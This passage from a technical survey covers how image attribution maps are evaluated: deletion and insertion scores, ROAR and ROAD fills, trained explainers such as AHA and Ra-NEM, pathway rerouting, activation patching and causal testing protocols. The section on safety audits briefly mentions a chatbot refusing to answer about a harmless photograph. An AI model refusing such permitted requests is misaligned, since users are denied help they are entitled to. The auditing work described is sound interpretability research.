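The scores work as intended for the model that needs only the gull. For the other two models, the order of the regions makes no difference, because they are interchangeable. With any map, the either-one model gets a poor deletion score and the both-needed model gets a poor insertion score. Many papers rank methods by the difference between the two scores, which is 0 for both of these models. Random rankings would also average 0 for the gull-only model. A difference of 0 can therefore mean that the map is useless or that no ranking could have done better.

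The deletion metric favours models that depend on a few features, because their output drops sharply once those features are removed. If a model has plenty of redundant evidence, its output stays high after the first removals even when the map is right. Comparing deletion scores for maps of two different networks therefore partly compares the networks. The model's confidence also affects the scores. If every output in the four-region example were half as large, the insertion score would also halve.

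The choice of images and fills can change which method scores higher. Schinagl and colleagues compared two methods on the same vision transformer. TIS measures the output with different subsets of tokens removed, while MDA searches for the patch order with the best insertion and deletion scores for each image. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills, insertion minus deletion was 0.496 for TIS and 0.456 for MDA. They then followed the protocol in MDA's code, which uses 5,000 images that the model classifies with high confidence, blur for insertion and black for deletion. With this protocol, the score was 0.565 for TIS and 0.624 for MDA.

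Changing only the fill had a smaller effect on the ranking. On the full validation set, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.254 with black, 0.280 with the mean colour and 0.323 with blur. But TIS stayed ahead of MDA on insertion minus deletion with all three fills. This suggests that comparisons within one experiment can be fairly robust to the fill, but that scores from papers with different fills are not comparable.

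### When the mask reveals the class

A model may respond strangely to partly filled images because it never trained on them. The ROAR benchmark addresses this by removing the top-ranked pixels from every image, training a new classifier on the altered images, and measuring its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels apparently contained the important evidence.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in this approach. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map ranks the object's pixels highest, so the benchmark removes them and leaves a gap on the same side. The new classifier can learn the answer from the gap's position, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

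They describe the problem using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the class information in the filled image, which limits how accurate a new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information that the pixels add once the mask is known, and this is what the benchmark should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information that the mask adds once the filled image is known. When the fill is one fixed colour, the gaps are visible in the image, so the third term is close to zero and does little to offset the second.

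Rong and colleagues tested how much the masks reveal by training a classifier on masks for images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, without any of the original pixels. With masks from Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of each image, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on full images.

The same method ranked worst of four variants when the benchmark removed the most relevant pixels first, but best when it removed the least relevant pixels first. Leakage through the mask can explain both results because it keeps accuracy high, which lowers a method's score in the first test and raises it in the second.

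ROAD makes the mask harder to see by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. Because neighbouring pixels may also be missing, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together, then adds a little noise. It also skips retraining the model.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under both removal orders and compared the rankings. When a fixed colour filled the removed regions, the rank correlation was about 0. With the new fill, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The new fill also made rankings with and without retraining similar, with a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

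Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is right, because they can share the same error. The new fill also has limits when the missing region is large. Like a mean-colour fill, it can make a hole in the sea look like water. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels and only average at finding important ones.

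Recent results confirm that the fill and the details of the test still matter. Trędowicz and colleagues compared nine methods on DeiT-III-B/16, a vision transformer. In their pixel-deletion test, which removed the least relevant pixels first and filled them with the mean colour, IGOS++ scored 65.3 and Integrated Gradients 44.7. In a second test, they kept only the top 10% of pixels and used ROAD's fill for the rest. The average probability of the target class was 45.1% for IGOS++ and 49.6% for Integrated Gradients. The tests differ in both the fill and the number of visible pixels, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the order.

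### A benchmark for segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an explanation has to show what supports a whole labelled area. In March 2026, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, published a benchmark for such explanations. For an area with the label "bird", they average the model's probability for "bird" over the area. They then replace the top-ranked 20% of pixels inside it with a mean value and calculate

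deletion drop = (average before − average after) / average before

If the average falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the relative drop is 0.5. A larger drop is better, unlike with the deletion score. The benchmark also measures how much the average rises when the same pixels are restored to an otherwise filled image, and how similar the map remains after slight changes to the picture, such as noise, blur or a different brightness.

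The table compares a gradient method and a removal method. The gradient method multiplies activations by gradients at each location. The removal method masks the squares of a 14×14 grid and records how far the average falls. VOC and SBD are collections of photographs with outlined objects.

| Dataset and method | Deletion drop | Insertion gain | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBD, gradients | 0.223 | 0.226 | 0.978 |
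| SBD, region removal | 0.453 | 0.097 | 0.827 |
| VOC, gradients | 0.287 | 0.060 | 0.978 |
| VOC, region removal | 0.522 | 0.031 | 0.821 |

Region removal was the most faithful method on deletion, but it was the least stable and had the lowest insertion gain. A cruder gradient method similar to Grad-CAM had the highest insertion gains, 0.281 on SBD and 0.123 on VOC. Sakib and colleagues explain that insertion tends to favour broad maps. A broad map restores parts from across the object early, which may be enough for the model to recognise it, even if its original output relied mostly on one part.

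The removal method has a large lead on deletion partly because it ranks squares by almost the same quantity that the test measures. Its lower stability is not necessarily a fault, because its map consists of measured effects. If the map changes after a slight change to the picture, the model's response to removal has probably changed too. A map that always highlighted the centre would be perfectly stable but would give the analyst no information about the model.

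Sakib and colleagues also combine the two kinds of evidence. If G is the gradient map and R the removal map, both scaled from 0 to 1, their default is

combined map = 0.65 × G × (1 + 0.35 × R) + 0.35 × R

The combined map had a larger deletion drop than the gradient map in all 17 runs, and it was more stable than the removal map. The study didn't include significance tests, and some averages combine very different values from different networks. For example, the gradient method's average sensitivity to pixels outside the target area was 0.982 on VOC, but the values for the three networks were about 2.57, 0.27 and 0.12.

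### Training a method on the test

Search methods test many masked versions of an image before producing a ranking. Two methods from 2026 instead train a network to predict a ranking that will score well, so explaining a new image takes only a fraction of a second.

Schinagl and colleagues call theirs AHA. An ordinary ranking is difficult to train with gradients because a tiny change in the map usually leaves the order unchanged. AHA gets around this as follows:

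1. A separate explainer network takes the image and a class and outputs a map.
2. The method averages the map over the squares of a grid, whose size varies at random from 7×7 to 28×28.
3. It gives each square a share of every rank instead of a single rank. The shares add up to 1 for each square and for each rank.
4. To select the top k squares, it adds up each square's shares of the first k ranks. The result is a soft mask, which blends the image with the fill.
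5. The classifier processes these blends, and training adjusts the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

The grid is partly a precaution against a risk that Schinagl and colleagues warn about, which is that an explainer trained on single pixels could learn to exploit fine patterns that happen to disrupt the classifier's predictions.

Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, attaches its explainer to the classifier's internal features. During training, it picks k at random, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, and tries to preserve the probability of the predicted class. Averaged over many values of k, this approximates the insertion score. Møller and colleagues point out that one ranking can be the best for every k only if the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1. That fails in the earlier example of the gull, water and sky, where the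 sky is the best single region but is not in the best pair.

Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four networks. The next best average was 0.455, for an older method, IBA, which was tested on only three of the networks. Ra-NEM averaged 0.490 on those three, so the missing network doesn't explain Ra-NEM's lead. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four networks but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532.

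The comparison on ROAD is more revealing for AHA because ROAD wasn't a training target. The table gives results on the 5,000 high-confidence images. The ROAD column is the score for removing the least relevant pixels first minus the score for removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
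| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |

AHA's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012 on ROAD. MDA, which also optimises the two scores directly, goes from 0.059 ahead of TIS to 0.045 behind it. A difference in scale between the tests is unlikely to explain this, because the gap between TIS and ViT-CX, which don't optimise the scores directly, is almost the same in both columns (0.079 and 0.080). Most of the advantage from direct optimisation therefore seems limited to the tests the methods optimised. AHA still comes first on ROAD, so its maps are at least competitive.

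Ra-NEM provides some evidence to the contrary. The main evaluation used blur for insertion and black for deletion. When Møller and colleagues trained a version with only random noise as the fill, it scored 0.465 on a ConvNeXt network, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three fills, so exploiting the particular fills in the test can't account for much of the score. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE did depend on the fill, though. It was 0.466 to 0.267 with black for both insertion and deletion, but only 0.261 to 0.198 with blur.

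As with search methods, a high score still shows that, with the fill used, the top-ranked pixels preserve the output and removing them damages it. But an average over thousands of images is weak evidence about a single map from a trained explainer. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area, because it predicts the ranking without testing it on the image. An analyst who depends on one map should run both the insertion and deletion tests on that image.

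A high score also doesn't show that the map has captured anything specific to the model. Schinagl and colleagues trained an AHA explainer for ViT-B/32 and used it, without further training, to explain ViT-B/16, a related transformer that splits images into smaller patches. It scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.624 for MDA, which had optimised its maps for ViT-B/16 itself. The two transformers probably rely on similar parts of objects, so the AHA maps may be largely right. But if ViT-B/16 had an unusual fault, an explainer trained for another model could not detect it.

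### Checks that use other evidence

A random-weight test checks whether a map depends on what the model has learned. The analyst replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, makes the map again, and compares it with the original. If the two maps are nearly identical, the method is probably tracing edges or objects in the image. Adebayo and colleagues introduced such tests in 2018 and, according to Sakib and colleagues, found that many methods' maps hardly depended on the weights.

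Trędowicz and colleagues ran this test on their own method, SEAMS, which searches each image for a small mask that preserves a chosen output. On 100 ImageNet photographs, masks from the trained and randomised networks had a correlation of 0.278 and an overlap of 0.042, where 1 means identical masks. The correlation was much higher, between 0.83 and 0.87, when they reran the method on the same trained network with a different random seed, so SEAMS passes the test. Masks for two different trained networks, a transformer and a ConvNeXt, had correlations of 0.27 to 0.33, so a correlation of about 0.3 may simply reflect the shared photograph.

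Passing the test is a weak requirement, because an explainer that used the classifier's trained features only to outline objects would also pass. Those features become meaningless when the weights are random, so the explainer would no longer find the objects. Ra-NEM uses the classifier's internal features too, so its average rank correlation of 0.051 doesn't establish Møller and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't just outline the object. The average is also close to zero partly because positive and negative values cancel. The correlations range from −0.096 on ConvNeXt to 0.182 on VGG16.

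The test would have the opposite result for AHA, because its explainer receives only the image and the class. Randomising the classifier would not change the map until someone retrained or refined the explainer. AHA's maps can therefore become out of date if the classifier changes, though this doesn't make them wrong for the original classifier.

A random-region control is simpler. The analyst shuffles the same regions many times, computes both scores for each random order with the same fill, and compares the averages with the map's scores. Suppose all 24 possible orders in the invented four-region example average 0.45 on deletion with black and 0.60 with the other fill. The map's scores of 0.325 and 0.55 are lower, and therefore better, by 0.125 and 0.05. These margins are more informative than the raw scores because the fill affects the random orders' scores too.

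The control can also show that a test is useless, as it did for the scattered black squares in the layer-masking experiments. For pixel maps, the analyst should shuffle connected blocks, since most maps highlight patches rather than scattered pixels. In photographs with the object in the middle, a second control could rank regions by distance from the centre. A map that barely beats this fixed ranking adds little information about the model.

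Planting a feature in the training images gives the analyst a known answer against which to check an explanation. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and fine-tuned a transformer on the altered images. The transformer's accuracy on sunglasses images with the circle rose to 100%. They then explained the fine-tuned transformer with an AHA explainer trained for the original one. The first map highlighted ordinary features of the class but not the circle. AHA can refine a map by taking a few training steps on the image, using the current classifier's outputs. Over five such steps, the highlighting moved to the circle.

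The demonstration is encouraging, but Schinagl and colleagues show only example images and not how often the method works. High accuracy on images with the circle also doesn't prove that the circle is decisive. An analyst could add the circle to pictures of other objects to see whether the model outputs "sunglasses". Running the same refinement on the original transformer would be a useful control, because a white circle is conspicuous and the method might highlight it even for a model that ignores it.

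The deletion test also penalises a map that highlights blocked evidence, such as the strip that couldn't affect the network's output. Removing the strip doesn't lower the output, so the map scores worse, but the score doesn't show where the error is. Other tests change a model's internal computation without changing its visible behaviour, then check whether the map changes.

### A short protocol

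An analyst can combine these checks in four steps:

1. Choose two fills before looking at the results, for example black and ROAD's blended fill. At least one should be a fill that the explanation method never used.
2. Compute insertion and deletion with each fill, and report all four scores. Reporting only the difference would hide cases like the either-one and both-needed models.
3. Repeat the tests with random orders of the same regions, and report how far the map beats them.
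4. Report the spread across images as well as the average, including the share of images on which the map does worse than its random orders.

Results can vary widely between images. In Trędowicz and colleagues' test with the top 10% of pixels, the target class had an average probability of 56.4% under the second-best method on ViT-B/16, with a standard deviation of 34.3 points. Since a probability can't go below 0 or above 100%, the method must have worked very well on some images and failed badly on others. Even SEAMS, with an average of 74.2%, had a standard deviation of 24.4 points.

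The number of steps a method takes to produce its map is also worth recording. Running SEAMS for 500 steps instead of 50 raised its pixel-deletion score from 64.9 to 68.3 but lowered its ROAD result from 79.6% to 73.1%. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the fall to sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels. Someone who reported only one of these tests could conclude that the longer run was better or worse, depending on the test.

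## Testing whether a highlighted region caused the output

Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and its explanation highlights a chest tube. Someone who asks whether the tube caused the output could mean any of three things:

- Did the tube change the output for this X-ray?
- Does the model rely on chest tubes in general?
- Do chest tubes cause collapsed lungs?

Replacing the tube in one image and running the model again shows only whether the tube affected the output for that X-ray. The model might use a tube only when the edge of the lung is hard to see, so an analyst needs to test many X-rays to find out whether it relies on tubes in general. No test on the model can establish what causes collapsed lungs. The tube is a result of the condition, because doctors insert it as treatment, so a model that depends on tubes may miss untreated patients.

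Even for a single image, the answer depends on what replaces the region. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare the original image x with a matched copy that lacks the visual cue q:

effect = z(x) − z(x without q)

Here z is the model's raw score for the class it originally chose. If the score falls from 6 to 4, the cue contributed 2 points relative to that copy, even if the predicted class stays the same.

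Tests that restore a region to a blank image show that the region can produce the output, but the model may have reached the same output on the original image through different internal steps.

### Same output, different computation

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To find out whether a high insertion score can hide it, they built a method, EQO, that optimises the insertion score directly, and then examined the network's internal activations. For each image, EQO learns five soft masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture, each lying inside the next larger one. If α is a mask, R the fill and k the share to keep, EQO minimises

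loss = −f(α ⊙ x + (1 − α) ⊙ R) + 0.1 × |sum of α − k × number of pixels|

The first term raises the raw score f for the class, and the second keeps the mask at its set size. The map is the average of the five masks.

To find the features behind the original prediction, Zhang and McMillan ran the network on the unmasked image and switched off channels (whole feature maps) near the end of the network. At each step they chose the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, and they stopped once the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off:

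ρ = insertion score with the channels off / normal insertion score

A low ρ means that the output for the masked images depends on the same channels as the output for the original. A ρ near 1 suggests rerouting through other channels. The table gives results on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. FG-VCE had the highest insertion scores among the existing methods.

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | ρ, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet-50 |
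|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| FG-VCE | 0.487 | 0.566 | 0.418 | 0.457 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.360 | 0.422 |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.626 | 0.423 | 0.458 |

EQO had by far the highest insertion scores, but it kept about 80% of its score when the channels behind the original prediction were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 barely changed any method's score, so the drops in the other methods' scores came from losing those particular channels. EQO also had the worst deletion scores on ImageNet, which wouldn't show up in a paper that reported only insertion.

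In another test, Zhang and McMillan started from a black image and used EQO to target each of 999 classes in turn. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the classes across six networks. A black image contains no evidence for any class, but the mask blends the black with a different fill colour, so the mask can form a pattern that the network classifies as the target.

The ρ results are less conclusive than the black-image test because probabilities level off near 1 and EQO maximizes the raw score. Suppose the target class in a two-class model leads by 2 points in raw score on the original image, for a probability of 0.88. Switching off certain channels reduces the lead by 2 points and lowers the probability to 0.50. If a mask raises the lead to 8, the same reduction leaves a lead of 6 and a probability of 0.998. The ratio would be close to 1, although the channels contribute as much as before.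 Calculating ρ from raw scores would show how much of EQO's result comes from this effect.

Comparing activations directly is also ambiguous. Zhang and McMillan say that the activations for EQO's masked images differ most from the original image's in both size and direction. Their VGG16 results support this for size, but Integrated Gradients' masked images differed more in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 compared with 0.34 for EQO.

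None of this shows that ordinary maps suffer from rerouting. EQO can set every pixel separately, and its maps broke into scattered fragments. Extremal Perturbation, an older method that also optimises masks but constrains their shape, had a ρ of 0.368 on VGG16 and 0.408 on ResNet-50. A search over a few dozen regions can form far fewer patterns than EQO, so it is probably less prone to rerouting, but the study did not test such searches.

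The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, works while EQO learns its masks, blocking any update that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The looser version in the table blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original image. With the strict version, the success rate on black images fell to 0.1% or less, and EQO's lead over FG-VCE shrank by about 90%. Some of that lost lead may have been legitimate, since the filter could also block good masks.

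A third version of ClipGrad had an unremarkable ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 but still succeeded for 95% of classes from a black image, so a low ρ doesn't rule out rerouting. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked patch tokens instead of channels. EQO's ρ was 0.453, slightly lower than that of the established methods SLOC (0.462) and AttnLRP (0.467), but the black-image test still revealed its rerouting, with a success rate of 99.5%.

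### Copying activations from one image to another

In activation patching, an analyst runs a model on two inputs, copies some internal activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes this test on nine models that process images and text, using pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Copying the activations at only the image tokens had most of the effect of copying them at all tokens, while copying them at only the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers. The image tokens therefore carried the information about colour, but this test can't show which part of the image it came from.

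Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use the technique to make maps for vision transformers. Their method, CAAP, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the photograph and on a blank white image, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Choose a patch. In the blank run, replace the tokens of that patch and its eight neighbours with those from the photograph, in the first two-thirds of the layers.
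3. Recalculate the token that summarises the image. It now draws on nine tokens from the photograph and on blank ones everywhere else. After the last copied layer, the nine tokens continue through the network too.
4. Record the class score as the attribution of the chosen patch, and repeat for every patch.

Tokens are copied instead of pixels because a small square of feathers on a white image may be unrecognisable, whereas its token already contains information from the rest of the bird. Izadi and colleagues found that tokens draw most heavily on others from the same object around the middle layers, and more on the background in later layers. Their maps scored best when copying stopped at an intermediate layer.

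The table compares deletion and insertion scores, as percentages, for CAAP and two simpler methods that use the same blocks of nine patches. One pastes the block's pixels into a blank image, and the other removes them from the photograph.

| Model | Deletion: paste | Deletion: remove | Deletion: CAAP | Insertion: paste | Insertion: remove | Insertion: CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 55.6 | 58.9 | 42.7 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
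| CLIP-L/14 | 43.9 | 60.4 | 34.4 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 49.8 | 59.8 | 43.1 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 61.1 | 64.8 |

CAAP improved deletion scores clearly on three models and slightly on the fourth. Its insertion scores were much closer to those of the pixel methods, except on ViT-L/16. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, removing pixels gave a better deletion score than CAAP (14.7 against 15.6) but a worse insertion score (62.2 against 64.9).

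These results suggest that CAAP ranks patches well, but because it intervenes on tokens, leakage between them can make its explanations wrong. If the gull's tokens contain information about the sea, CAAP could highlight the gull even in a model that relies only on the sea.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from a transformer trained to count objects. In its middle layers, the tokens at an object's position also carried information about the total count, and patching transferred that information to another image. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) therefore trace each feature vector back to the pixels that contributed to it, instead of assuming those pixels are at its position.

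CAAP also tests one small neighbourhood at a time, and Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture interactions between patches. The mixture of photograph tokens and blank tokens is an internal state that no ordinary image would produce.

Wang and Lu avoid the blank image by copying activations from the matched picture without the cue. They replace only the activations at the cue's location, one layer at a time, and calculate

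share undone = [z(x) − z(x with the activations replaced)] / [z(x) − z(x without q)]

For example, suppose removing the sea from the input lowers the score from 6 to 4. If replacing the sea's activations in an early layer lowers the score to 4.2, it reproduces 90% of the effect. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the score only to 5.8, it reproduces 10%.

According to Wang and Lu, the cue's influence first spreads beyond its original location while local replacement still works, and later local replacement has little effect. A weak result in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the region was irrelevant, because its influence may have moved to other tokens. An analyst who wants to know whether the pixels in a region affected the output should change those pixels.

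### What attributions alone cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using attributions to infer the effect of a change, instead of running the model again, can fail completely for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's total response relative to a baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

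The theorem concerns how the output responds when a feature changes within some range around its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline includes values outside that range, as a black baseline usually does.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally qualify.

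Suppose an analyst wants to know whether brightening a region would raise the output or lower it. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model doesn't, both for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

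A model whose only feature is brightness shows why. Suppose its output is 0.1 at a baseline brightness of 0 and 0.9 at the current brightness of 0.5. A complete method must assign brightness an attribution of 0.8, the difference between the two outputs, whether the output is rising, falling or flat between 0.4 and 0.6. If the output is instead 0.9 at both points, the attribution is zero, even if a slight change in brightness would alter the output sharply.

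The bound describes the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ten networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies) and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all five methods were close to chance on images.

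The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they are only weak evidence about region scores. The theorem extends to groups of features, and it also applies to XRAI when XRAI starts from Integrated Gradients, because grouping the pixel scores adds no information about the model.

However, the theorem covers only changes that stay away from the baseline, such as making the sea slightly darker. It doesn't cover replacing the sea with a black fill, which is the baseline itself. Shapley values don't show what that replacement would do either, since they are identical for the waterbird model that needs only one of the two regions and the model that needs both.

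The theorem doesn't apply to some tests. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. If the analyst knows that the model is linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. Leave-one-out scores and LIME fall outside the theorem because they aren't complete, although that alone doesn't make them reliable. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity.

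For larger changes, the dependable option is to run the model repeatedly. To test whether a feature matters, Bilodeau and colleagues try n random values of it and check whether the output responds. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the width of the range, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 30 runs give a sensitivity of about 96%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, exceeding 90% sensitivity would take an estimated 20,000 runs, even for a model whose output changes fairly slowly. A narrower test, such as checking how a model responds to 50 particular backgrounds, takes only 51 runs, including one for the original.

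*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which arises when features are strongly correlated and equally good models can use them differently. It proposes averaging attributions over several models, which can give correlated features fairer scores. However, the average describes the group of models rather than the particular one an analyst may need to check.

### A procedure for causal claims

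An analyst should begin with a claim that a test could contradict, such as "In photographs of gulls over the sea, replacing the sea with other scenery lowers this model's probability for 'waterbird' by at least 0.2 on average." This claim specifies the model, output, region, replacement, kind of image and size of the effect, almost all of which are missing from a claim like "The model looks at the sea."

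The replacement should be plausible. For Waterbirds, Wang and Lu rebuild the picture with the same bird and a different background, using the process that created the dataset. They exclude pairs in which the cue is still present, other content has changed substantially or the editing is obvious. It is best to make such exclusions before seeing the model's outputs, so that the results can't influence them.

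Testing a single replacement isn't enough, because replacing sea with forest adds trees as well as removing the sea. If the waterbird probability falls with forest but not with a city street, the model is probably treating trees as evidence for a landbird, and the missing sea may not matter much.

The analyst then compares the result with edits to control regions of equal size. For a chest tube, the analyst could use the same method to edit a strip of the same length and width elsewhere in the X-ray. If the sea covers too much of the photograph to leave room for a control region, the analyst can replace it with a different picture of the sea. If replacing the sea with forest lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and replacing it with another sea lowers the probability to 0.8, editing alone accounts for about 0.1 of the 0.6 drop.

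Regions also need joint tests, since one can hide or depend on the effect of another. With two regions, four pictures cover every combination. In this invented example, the numbers are probabilities for "waterbird":

| Bird | Sea | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Crow | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Replacing the sea lowers the probability by 0.6 when the bird is a gull and by 0.7 when it is a crow, while replacing the gull lowers it by only 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the background. The model therefore relies mainly on the background, whichever bird is present. If the probability for the crow over the sea had been 0.1 instead, the background would matter only when there was a gull. When a map highlights many regions, the analyst can at least replace all of them together and compare the effect with that of replacing each one separately.

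Finally, the analyst repeats the test across images. Suppose the probability falls by 0.30 on average over 100 randomly chosen gull photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.38, which supports the claim that the average fall is at least 0.2. The large standard deviation means the effect varies widely between photographs, so the average can't show the size of the effect in any one of them.

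An analyst who formed the hypothesis by looking at the maps should test it on new photographs, including ones where the map doesn't highlight the sea. Wang and Lu keep only cases where removing the cue has at least a minimum effect. That suits their study of how such effects spread through a network, but using the same filter here would exaggerate how much a model relies on the sea in general.

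## Finding the image regions behind safety-relevant decisions

An audit of a vision model often starts from a mistake, such as a detector missing a pedestrian, a diagnostic model reporting the wrong disease, or a chatbot refusing to answer a question about a harmless photograph. Before looking for the region responsible, the auditor must decide which output to explain, and the predicted class is often the wrong choice.

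### Choosing the output

Suppose a detector draws a box around a parked car but misses the pedestrian beside it. A map for "car" only explains why the detector found the car. To study the miss, the auditor should take the highest "pedestrian" score among the candidate boxes where the person is standing, including those the detector discarded. The auditor can then change regions of the image and see whether this score rises, as in the region searches on missed objects.

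The useful output to explain for a wrong diagnosis is the score for the wrong disease minus the score for the right one. For a refusal, it is the log-probability of the refusal minus that of a normal answer.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to which images need explaining. *LFA* (2026), short for Layer Feature Attention, notes that averaging precision over classes can hide individual missed objects, so it counts a video frame as an error if any real object lacks a sufficiently overlapping detection of the same class. A single miss may still be harmless. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software that follows objects between frames loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A region that hides the car in 14 consecutive frames therefore matters much more than one that hides it in a single frame.

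### Regions that lower a model's competence

Sometimes a model fails because an image contains something that was absent from its training data. In *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) trained a classifier on simulated pictures of an empty moon and tested it on pictures with astronauts and buildings. Ten methods that explain the predicted class highlighted only 18% to 39% of the pixels in these unfamiliar objects. Grad-CAM highlighted 32.5%, but it also highlighted about 29% of the familiar pixels, so its maps barely distinguished the two.

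Pohland and Tomlin therefore explain a different output, the model's competence, which is the probability that its prediction is correct. They estimate a lower bound:

competence ≥ P(prediction correct, if the image is familiar) × P(image is familiar)

If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the bound is 0.095, even though the classifier would be confident on a familiar image. They compared five ways to find the regions that lower competence:

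- Cropping computes the competence of each grid cell alone.
- Masking hides everything except one segment.
- Perturbation alters one segment and measures how much competence rises.
- Gradients averages, over each segment, how strongly small pixel changes affect competence.
- Reconstruction hides a segment and uses a second network to redraw it from the classifier's features. A large error suggests that the segment is unfamiliar.

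The researchers labelled the unfamiliar pixels by hand in three datasets. In the second, the classifier had trained on speed limits of 30 km/h and above, and the unfamiliar part was the "2" on a 20 km/h sign. In the third, it had trained on the woods and grass of a park but not on the area around a pavilion. These are the percentages of unfamiliar pixels that each method found:

| Method | Moon | Speed limits | Park |
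|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 70.0 | 54.4 | 48.5 |
| Masking | 33.1 | 20.3 | 29.0 |
| Perturbation | 29.7 | 32.2 | 22.5 |
| Gradients | 51.3 | 61.0 | 81.1 |
| Reconstruction | 88.9 | 58.1 | 79.4 |

Reconstruction did best overall, although on the road signs only 26% of the pixels it highlighted belonged to the "2". However, the hand labels mark what was missing from the training images, which isn't necessarily what lowered the competence score. Reconstruction doesn't use that score, while perturbation tests it directly. Perturbation's poor results could mean that some unfamiliar pixels had little effect on the score, or that the altered segments looked unfamiliar too. An auditor could use reconstruction to suggest a region, then replace that region and check whether the competence score rises.

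### Cues that nobody suspected

Finding a spurious cue is much easier when the auditor already knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the case where the auditor doesn't know. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

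To confirm that a model relied on its cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes:

spurious score = share of these images that the model moves to the cue's class

A model counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85. The comparison models were normal models that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then generated explanation maps for images that contained the tag and compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical.

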